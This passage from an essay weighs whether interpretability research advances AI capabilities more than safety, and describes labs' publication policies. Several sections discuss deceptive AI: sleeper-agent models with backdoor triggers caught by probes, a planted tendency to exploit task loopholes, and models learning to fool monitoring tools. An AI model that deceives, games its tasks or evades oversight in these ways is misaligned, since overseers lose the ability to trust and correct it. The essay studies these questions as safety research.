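Much of what Amodei and FAS want isn't a capability gain of the kind in the calculation. Making it legal for a bank to use a model for mortgages doesn't make the model more capable. Wider use does bring in money, some of which pays for training the next model, but that effect is indirect, and any other improvement that helped a company sell AI would have it too. A more direct danger is that a wrong explanation can satisfy a regulator and let a company deploy a model where an opaque one would rightly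 have been kept out. The benefit therefore depends on whether the explanations are accurate enough for the decisions based on them.

### Segerie's critique and his second thoughts

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, doubted that interpretability was accurate or useful enough for anything important. His *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued that for any goal someone wants to achieve with interpretability, there is probably a better way to achieve it without interpretability.

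Segerie's main example was detecting deception. If a researcher finds a feature in a network that responds to guns, the feature alone can't show whether the model is dangerous or simply able to recognise a gun. Deception may not have a feature of its own either, because a model that had never planned to seize power might still do so when an opportunity came up. He thought ordinary prompting was much more likely than interpretability to reveal deception in a real model.

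Segerie also gave reasons why the field might do harm. Capability researchers have clear measures to improve, such as speed and accuracy, and safety researchers mostly don't, so a finding is easier to turn into a faster model than into better oversight. His example was the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. Nobody had used it to build a deception monitor, but engineers had used a very similar method to speed up models by letting them skip the remaining layers when an early prediction was good enough. Segerie noted that the engineers' paper didn't cite the logit lens, so this is another case where two groups probably had the same idea independently.

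He also worried that interpretability could create false confidence. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, had looked convincing until researchers tested them and found most of them misleading. Another worry was that the focus on interpretability led people to neglect other work. At the end of one training programme for new safety researchers in June 2023, 14 of 16 projects were on interpretability.

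Richard Ngo replied that Segerie was judging basic science by the wrong standard, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Ngo did agree that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that Segerie's two main complaints, that capability researchers can use the results and that a model trained against a tool may learn to fool it, apply to any method for building aligned models. Taken seriously, they are an argument for a long pause in AI development, and Segerie did want to wait a couple of decades.

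Ryan Greenblatt's reply was closer to Segerie's side. He thought mechanistic interpretability would have to meet a very ambitious standard to help with a question like whether a model is deceiving people. Researchers would need to explain nearly all of what randomly chosen parts of a model do. By his standard, a good enough explanation would let someone build a model as capable as the original would have been with 90% of its training. For a model with a trillion parameters, he estimated that a full explanation would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Existing explanations typically performed worse than a far smaller model, even though researchers had chosen the easiest parts to explain.

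If Greenblatt is right, an auditor who wants to rule out deception needs to understand nearly everything about a model, whereas H3's designers needed to know only one thing about attention heads. Mechanistic work would then help capabilities for years before it did much for safety, the reverse of what Olah expected. But Greenblatt limited his claim to methods that build up an explanation from small components. He thought that simpler methods that look for one property of the whole model, a category that includes probes, could be useful without such complete understanding.

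Around January 2025, Segerie reviewed his essay, estimated how likely its claims were to be true, and gave low odds to the objection that interpretability helps capabilities. He put the chance that the world was too poorly coordinated for public interpretability research at less than 10%, and the chance that useful safety tools would also do harm by helping capabilities at 10% to 30%. He no longer expected sparse autoencoders to help capabilities much if they became useful for safety, and he doubted that H3 would last. It also seemed to him easier to remove abilities from a model with interpretability than to add them. Still, he wouldn't have been very surprised if the field one day led to a completely new kind of model that learned from much less data.

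He kept most of his doubts about interpretability's value for safety. He remained fairly confident that it encourages a false sense of control, and he thought people had so far learned more about deception from behavioural tests than from interpretability. One of the field's best-known critics had therefore lowered his estimate of its effect on capabilities without raising his estimate of its effect on safety by much. He did this before Alibaba released models with gated attention and Goodfire trained models on internal features, so his grades might be different today.

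### What safety has gained so far

A claimed safety benefit should be judged by the same standards as a claimed capability gain, including how it compares with what simpler methods achieve and whether it also occurs outside experiments.

Anthropic's auditing exercise is among the most relevant results. Amodei describes how one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise was a more realistic version of the game that Olah's group played with image classifiers. It doesn't establish that the successful teams needed the tools, because they could also study the model's behaviour, and someone had planted the fault.

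Anthropic researchers have also used simple probes to detect "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. Segerie was very surprised by how well the probes worked in new situations, and this was one of the results that made him more optimistic. He wanted to know whether they would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. A sparse autoencoder might fail on a sleeper agent altogether if researchers fit it to ordinary text, because without the trigger there may be no sign of the bad behaviour.

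Comparisons with other methods have been less encouraging. In his review, Segerie couldn't name one mechanistic technique that did better than older methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. He mentions a possible exception from the company Sieve, which claimed that sparse autoencoders let it control a model more precisely than prompting or fine-tuning could, on a task with prompts so long that the model tended to ignore its instructions. If true, this would be a practical success, but it made a commercial product more reliable rather than revealing a hidden danger.

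The best measurement is Goodfire's 31% reduction in hallucinations, which used probes and no further training and had a clear baseline. But the task-writing method followed within months. Together, the two results support a modest version of the commenter's worry, since a general tool with a good safety use was quickly applied to capability research.

According to Nanda, companies were still only experimenting with interpretability in audits in February 2026. A company decision based on such an audit would be much stronger evidence of a safety benefit. For example, a developer that delayed a release because of something it saw inside a model would show that it trusted the tool enough to accept the losses from a delay. A system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model, is weaker evidence when it merely includes an interpretability analysis, because the company might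 have acted the same way whatever the result. Amodei expected interpretability tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides to deploy its most capable models, and the company aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

The benefit doesn't depend on reaching such reliability. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues for interpretability as one imperfect check among several, valuable because its errors differ from those of other checks. If behavioural tests catch 80 of 100 deceptive models, a probe that catches half of all deceptive models and fails for unrelated reasons would catch about 10 of the remaining 20. If the probe misses all 20, it adds nothing, however high its overall score. The existing evidence supports this modest goal better than the hope of a complete explanation. The probe's value also depends on developers not training against it in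 a way that makes it unreliable.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Segerie and Amodei disagree about whether interpretability improves an audit, and Anthropic could test this by repeating its exercise with many teams and giving a random half of them interpretability tools. The test would need many faults, including some that arose naturally in training, and would have to count false alarms as well as successes. If the teams with tools did better, that would answer Segerie's objection for current models, but not for much more capable ones that might try to hide something.

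Researchers could also test Greenblatt's claim by choosing components of a model at random, explaining each one, replacing it with what the explanation predicts, and measuring how much worse the model performs. His argument would be much weaker if performance fell only slightly, or if partial explanations were good enough to find deception in audits.

Two groups of developers could test Olah's expectation by trying to improve the same model with equal computing power, one using interpretability tools and the other using automated search. If the group with the tools built a better model but couldn't predict its failures any better, it would have gained the capability without the safety benefit that Olah expected to come with it.

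The commenter's comparison needs to judge capability and safety papers by the same rules. A study of randomly chosen findings could count both safety and capability uses, and record when anyone else made the same discovery. That would replace the invented probabilities in the calculation with measured ones, at least for published work.

Rare insights are much harder to study. If each finding has a 1% chance of leading to a major advance, a sample of 100 findings has a 37% chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 findings. Even then, the result would describe past findings, which may be a poor guide to a field whose tools are changing. People will probably keep disagreeing about this, based more on their general views of scientific progress than on interpretability itself.

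Even perfect data would not settle the whole dispute. Amodei thinks that wider use of AI is largely good and that its progress can't be stopped, while Segerie wants society to slow that progress down for decades. Events in politics and industry may show whether a slowdown is possible. But people who agreed on every number in the calculation could still disagree about how many months of safety progress would justify one month of capability progress.

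## How researchers decide what to publish

Nobody has shown whether interpretability as a whole helps capabilities or safety more, but researchers still have to decide who sees each result. In April 2023, four months after H3 appeared, Hobbhahn and Chan proposed deciding case by case how widely to share a result, based on how much it is likely to benefit safety and capabilities. They called this differential publishing.

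### Hobbhahn and Chan's procedure

Hobbhahn and Chan first argue for openness. Making AI safe probably requires many people to combine partial solutions, and they can't build on work they haven't seen. Openness matters most to newcomers, who aren't sent private drafts. Researchers also need publications to get jobs and grants, and they check their evidence more carefully when they expect critics to read it. Conference papers draw academics into the field, and interpretability is easier to publish at conferences than more speculative safety research.

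The main risk of publishing is that it may advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two recent capability papers that cited the induction-head work as a core motivation, which the papers' authors had confirmed. They thought interpretability had otherwise contributed very little to capabilities, but gave two reasons not to rely on that record. First, a tool good enough to help safety will probably help capabilities too, so the lack of harm may only mean that the tools are still weak. Second, as Chan also argued about H3, a few findings have most of the impact, so a run of harmless ones is weak evidence that later ones will be harmless. Publication also can't be undone, because copies survive and readers can rebuild a method from memory.

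The researcher then chooses among four levels of release:

1. **A private document** goes to a few people whom the researcher trusts to keep it confidential.
2. **A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum** is public, but an unusually large share of its readers care about safety.
3. **A preprint** reaches academics, who rarely count blog posts as research.
4. **A conference paper** has the widest and most mixed readership and earns the most prestige.

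Readership doesn't always follow this order. Nanda's analysis of grokking circulated widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

Hobbhahn and Chan think most of the direct safety benefit comes from a small community working on similar problems, so a researcher should ask what a wider audience would add. They recommend the most caution with foundational insights, which could change how developers design or train models. Detection methods such as probes seem less risky to them, and they see very little risk in another example of a known kind of circuit (a group of components that carry out a task together). They advise researchers who are unsure to ask someone more senior, and tell people doing a first project without a mentor not to worry much.

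### Five opinions

Hobbhahn and Chan also asked other researchers for their views. One contributor, listed only as Richard, thought it was straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research, and that the field had much bigger things to worry about. Stephen Casper questioned whether interpretability deserved special treatment, since any basic research on machine learning could have the same side effects. He pointed out that most methods that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, which is a reason to publish them. If a project was too risky to publish, he thought it was often better not to do it.

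Nanda also cared more about which projects people choose than about what they publish. He wanted a large field that valued understanding, and would be sad to see one where the way to gain status was to make models better. He thought it was worth asking whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought tracing indirect effects, such as what others might one day build on a fundamental insight, was too hard and too paralysing to be worthwhile. He named the induction-head paper as an example of the direct effects that concerned him, but his question would not have stopped its publication, because the paper taught researchers a lot about transformers.

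Lucius Bushnaq was more worried. He thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still very bad at explaining networks. He expected that detecting deception would require understanding networks well enough to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any automatic training. He thought people who knew that much could probably also make far better models, so he wanted the field to agree on confidentiality rules before it had anything important to hide. A commenter with a similar standard doubted that anyone could tell safe insights from dangerous ones before publication, and expected the difference to become clear only years afterward.

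The fifth contributor was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human goals. He said that, if he had magic powers of coordination, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared their research freely with each other but not with anyone else.

These opinions are closer on what to do in 2023 than they seem. Soares also thought the field needed to grow and was far from any insight that would greatly improve capabilities. The main disagreement was about what to do if interpretability started to work well.

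### A closed network

*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023) describes a less ambitious version of this community. People at different organisations would share their findings with one another and promise not to use them to advance the most capable models. Members would still get help and criticism from colleagues elsewhere, and developers who hadn't made the promise wouldn't see the results.

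Soares expects interpretability to produce serious capability gains before it produces enough understanding to make AI safe, so researchers would have to stop publishing at some point in between. He acknowledges that secrecy slows research, and that open publication could in principle improve the odds of a good outcome even if it brought powerful AI sooner, though he doubts that it does in practice. He considers it much more urgent to stop people from openly publishing research that directly aims at capabilities.

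He doesn't say how researchers would know when to stop publishing openly. One commenter suggested stopping once "it feels like you're really getting somewhere", and then working only with people under confidentiality agreements. The commenter also wanted a central list of trusted people and a forum off the public internet. But by then, researchers would already have published the findings that led up to the breakthrough.

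A closed network would lose feedback from everyone outside it. Another commenter argued that this loss matters more if interpretability is like PyTorch, the widely used software for building neural networks, which improves because thousands of people complain, fix small faults and add options. People who picture interpretability as a single big insight can easily underestimate the loss, in the commenter's view. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead if it meant everyone had good tools for looking inside models.

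A closed network would also be hard for newcomers to join, because members admit people they already trust, and someone without contacts earns trust mainly by publishing. An academic who discussed Hobbhahn and Chan's advice said that colleagues who wrote many capability papers would switch to interpretability if it was interesting or prestigious. They were going to publish something either way, so a closed network would have little to offer them.

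Another difficulty is that many interpretability researchers work for companies that build and sell models, and they can't easily promise that their employer won't use a finding. A network that excluded these companies would lose many of the field's most experienced people.

Secrets are harder to keep in larger groups. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the AI safety start-up Conjecture, includes a calculation of the odds. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and one person's slip doesn't affect another's, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that all of them will. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. For a network of 200 people who are each 99% reliable, it would be 13%. But a remark to one outsider does much less damage than a published paper, and keeping a result secret even temporarily delays its use, so a network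 that sometimes leaks could still do some good.

Nobody in these discussions could point to a working model for restricting research to a trusted group that spanned more than one organisation. James Payor, who admired Anthropic's research on transformers but thought publishing it was harmful, wanted researchers to keep such ideas within a "local cluster". Asked how that would work, he said he mostly meant a single research group and had no better answer for independent researchers or small organisations. He wondered about a website where authors could choose their readers, perhaps with a legal promise attached, but couldn't picture it working. More practically, he suggested invitation-only workshops.

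### Choosing safer projects

Casper and Nanda would rather researchers avoid dangerous projects than do them and hide the results. To do that, researchers need a way to recognise such projects in advance, and people proposed several methods in 2023.

In *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Justin Shovelain and Elliot McKernon of the research group Convergence Analysis list three options for researchers. The simplest is to work on a safety topic that isn't useful for capabilities. The second is to choose a safer part of interpretability. The third is to do the research cautiously, staying informed about how such findings can help capabilities and thinking carefully about who sees the findings.

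Shovelain and McKernon think it is much safer to study what an AI values than what it plans, because developers could use knowledge of its plans to make it plan better. They also prefer explanations meant for people to ones an AI could use to improve itself. A narrow study of one small model is unlikely to help capabilities, though the methods behind it might. If careful researchers leave the field, companies may do the same work less carefully, but Shovelain and McKernon suspect the effect would be small because commercial researchers already vastly outnumber those careful researchers.

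The distinction between values and plans is reasonable but would rarely decide a case. Induction heads, attention sinks and retrieval heads concern how a model moves information around rather than values or plans.

Nicholas Kross proposed asking whether a project gives people more control over a model. By his rules of thumb, a project is dangerous if it shows more clearly how a model thinks without providing a reliable way to change it, or if it makes powerful models easier to train. It is less dangerous if it helps to steer a model, or makes a model safer but somewhat less capable. He also imagined a sealed laboratory that studies only interpretability. If it publishes its results, every developer can use them. If it shares them only with a few leading companies, those companies will probably use them to get better performance from their models, and if it shares them with nobody, it has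 wasted its donors' money.

Kross's first rule flags induction heads, but it also flags most other findings about how networks work, and most of those led to no capability gains. His more relaxed view of steering flags too little, as does Hobbhahn and Chan's view of probes. Goodfire's feature rewards, which use probes for steering, would count as fairly safe under both sets of advice, yet the task-writing method built on them within months. A probe's risk evidently depends much more on whether developers can use it as a cheap reward than on what it detects.

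A participant in another LessWrong discussion in 2023 wanted to replace such judgments with measurement. The participant recommended, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* does, that researchers report general capability scores beside safety scores, so that readers wouldn't have to trust the researchers' intuitions.

Feature rewards also show a limit of this test, which covers only the model that the researchers trained. The general benchmarks that Prasad and colleagues reported hardly changed, so by this measure their method had no capability externality, but its later use involved different models and a different goal. Reporting both scores is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and would expose a safety method whose main effect is to make a model more capable.

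### Three stated policies

MIRI adopted the strictest publication policy. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's research was mostly theoretical, but its reasons for withholding results apply equally well to interpretability.

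MIRI thought it couldn't tell in advance what its ideas would lead to, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory was central to the discovery of methods that recognise cats in photographs. MIRI would want to share a theory of alignment widely if it resembled interval arithmetic, but sharing one that resembled probability theory might do harm. Finding out which kind a theory is can take years, so MIRI was prepared to delay publication for a very long time.

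The policy was also meant to let researchers explore ideas first and worry about publishing them later. Some had been avoiding ideas that might help capabilities, and reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI thought the policy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and expected to feel the full effect of most of these drawbacks.

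Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress in the research directions that the institute had started in 2017. *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Soares's verdict that they had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep focusing on them. It is unclear whether secrecy was to blame, because the problems were very hard and no open version of the project exists for comparison. But secrecy made the failure less useful, because outsiders couldn't learn from the unpublished attempts or judge whether the ideas had been dangerous.

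Under the policy Conjecture published in July 2022, every project was secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Private projects were known to members of named groups, which could include other organisations. New technical projects that could conceivably advance capabilities were secret by default. An appointed coordinator, initially the chief executive, Connor Leahy, knew about every project. A private project could become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company agreed. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret would be dismissed.

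If a published technique made networks faster to train, Conjecture treated even its own interest in the technique as sensitive, because news of that interest could draw attention to the technique. A reader objected that most of Conjecture's document described a process and that, apart from five examples, it didn't explain how to decide whether an idea was dangerous.

Conjecture soon heard that its secrecy limited outside feedback. Ben Pace, commenting on *Conjecture* (2022), a retrospective by Leahy, Black and colleagues, recalled that his main advice to the company had been to publish its ideas so that he and others could evaluate them. Conjecture later turned to a different research plan, called cognitive emulation, and many of its interpretability researchers left. There is no sign that the secrecy policy caused either change, but the interpretability team was stable for too little time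 under the policy to show much about whether it worked.

Anthropic decides what to publish by type of research. Its 2023 *Core views on AI safety* said that the company generally doesn't publish capability research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. This category includes work that makes language models more efficient. Interpretability belongs to "alignment science", which the company didn't restrict in this way. The same policy was still on its website in July 2026.

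A reader thought this line was too simple, because Hyena's designers had credited Anthropic's interpretability research. Someone at Anthropic replied that the company didn't consider any area automatically safe to publish. It weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and had a formal review for difficult cases. They gave no details of what Anthropic regarded as safe, saying that discussing this would be irresponsible. Outsiders therefore know that a review exists, but not whether it has ever stopped an interpretability paper.

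### What laboratories published and withheld in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic still publishes detailed findings about models it has sold. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring attention heads and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One middle-layer head matches words by sound. At the word "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break that followed "dream", which helps the model predict that a new line comes next. This is a clear example, in a much larger model, of the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

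Luger and colleagues released the tool's visual interface, instructions for connecting it to other models, and demonstrations on some of Haiku's heads and all the heads of a small open model from Google. They left out the software that calculates the data, along with some functions, such as typing in a new text to see how a head responds. They don't give a reason, but the software may depend on Anthropic's internal systems. They suggest asking Claude to write a replacement, so they evidently weren't trying to stop others from having one. Hobbhahn and Chan would probably consider most of the paper low-risk, since it adds detail about a known kind of head.

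Google DeepMind's publication rules show how hard it can be to tell safety from commercial secrecy. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company had tightened these rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members before they could publish, and one researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some papers completely, including some with sensitive information about its Gemini models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back work that made Google's models look weak and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's.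 All three accounts rely on the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another.

The embargo fits either a commercial or a safety motive, because a paper about a better architecture helps both commercial rivals and careless developers. The papers about weaknesses are better evidence of motive, because a company that cared mainly about safety would want people to know about flaws, perhaps after allowing time to fix them. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues in *career update* that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and little time. Protecting sales would explain hiding flaws in Google's own models, but it is a weaker explanation for hiding flaws in OpenAI's. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel or to give OpenAI time to fix them. Overall, the report points to commercial motives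 for at least part of the change.

Commercial secrecy can still slow the spread of a capability insight, since rivals who must wait six months for a paper are delayed equally whatever the reason. But the company that made the discovery can use it immediately, which Soares's network would forbid. Safety and commercial motives are also hard to separate at Anthropic, whose refusal to publish capability research may be sincere but also protects the products it sells.

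None of these accounts mentions interpretability, and Nanda's team at DeepMind has continued to share its plans. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk from December 2025, describes a strategy that Nanda had published the day before. The team would stop aiming for a complete explanation of a model and favour methods it could test on current models, using tasks connected to a concrete safety goal. This is only weak evidence of openness, because a company can approve publishing a strategy much more easily than publishing a discovery about Gemini. The new strategy may also produce results that developers can use more easily, although the team chooses its tasks for safety.

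Companies differ in how much capability research they share. OpenAI published no measurement of its softmax term, while Alibaba published its full comparison of gates. Anthropic says it generally does not publish that kind of research. If a safety-minded laboratory withholds an interpretability finding, a competitor can still find a better architecture by trial and error and publish it.

### Applying the procedure to two findings

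Hobbhahn and Chan's procedure would have called for caution with both induction heads and attention sinks, for different reasons. The table uses only what researchers could have known when each paper came out.

| Question | Induction heads, 2022 | Attention sinks, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of finding was it? | A general mechanism behind in-context learning | A general behaviour of attention, with a method that used it |
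| What could it do for safety? | A lot, as early evidence that researchers could explain an important ability | Little that was obvious |
| What could it do for capability? | Show designers what a substitute for attention must do | Make long conversations much cheaper |
| Who else was close? | Recall tests for networks already existed | Several groups were studying related behaviour |
| First release under the procedure | Private circulation, then probably public | Private circulation |

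A careful reader of the induction-head paper could have noticed at the time that it might help capabilities research. Its "smeared key" had given one-layer models in-context learning, and an architecture designer could copy it directly. The case for publishing was that the field was small and needed newcomers, and the paper was one of its most persuasive results.

Under the procedure, Anthropic would first have shown the paper to a few trusted people. They would probably have approved it, because hardly anyone could then name a case in which interpretability had improved a model. They might have asked the team to remove the smeared-key experiment, which provided some of the paper's best causal evidence. Removing it would have had a limited effect, since Anthropic had already described the basic mechanism publicly in 2021.

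Hobbhahn and Chan's procedure flags the induction-head work, but this is a weak test because they wrote the procedure after H3 and Hyena and used that work as an example of the danger. Attention sinks are a fairer test because Xiao and colleagues published their paper several months after the procedure.

The procedure gives the strongest case for withholding the paper on attention sinks. The paper offered little for safety and let models handle long conversations with much less computation, so someone who weighed only those two effects would have kept it private. But other groups were already close, and secrecy would probably have delayed StreamingLLM by a few months at most. Hobbhahn and Chan's list of considerations doesn't include how soon someone else would publish the same thing. Adding that question would have greatly weakened the case for withholding the paper.

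Xiao and colleagues also had no reason to consult such a procedure, since they were trying to make chatbots cheaper to run. Differential publishing only restrains researchers who already worry about capabilities. Here, Anthropic's team would have been expected to delay work that they had a good safety reason to publish, while Xiao's team would have been unaffected.
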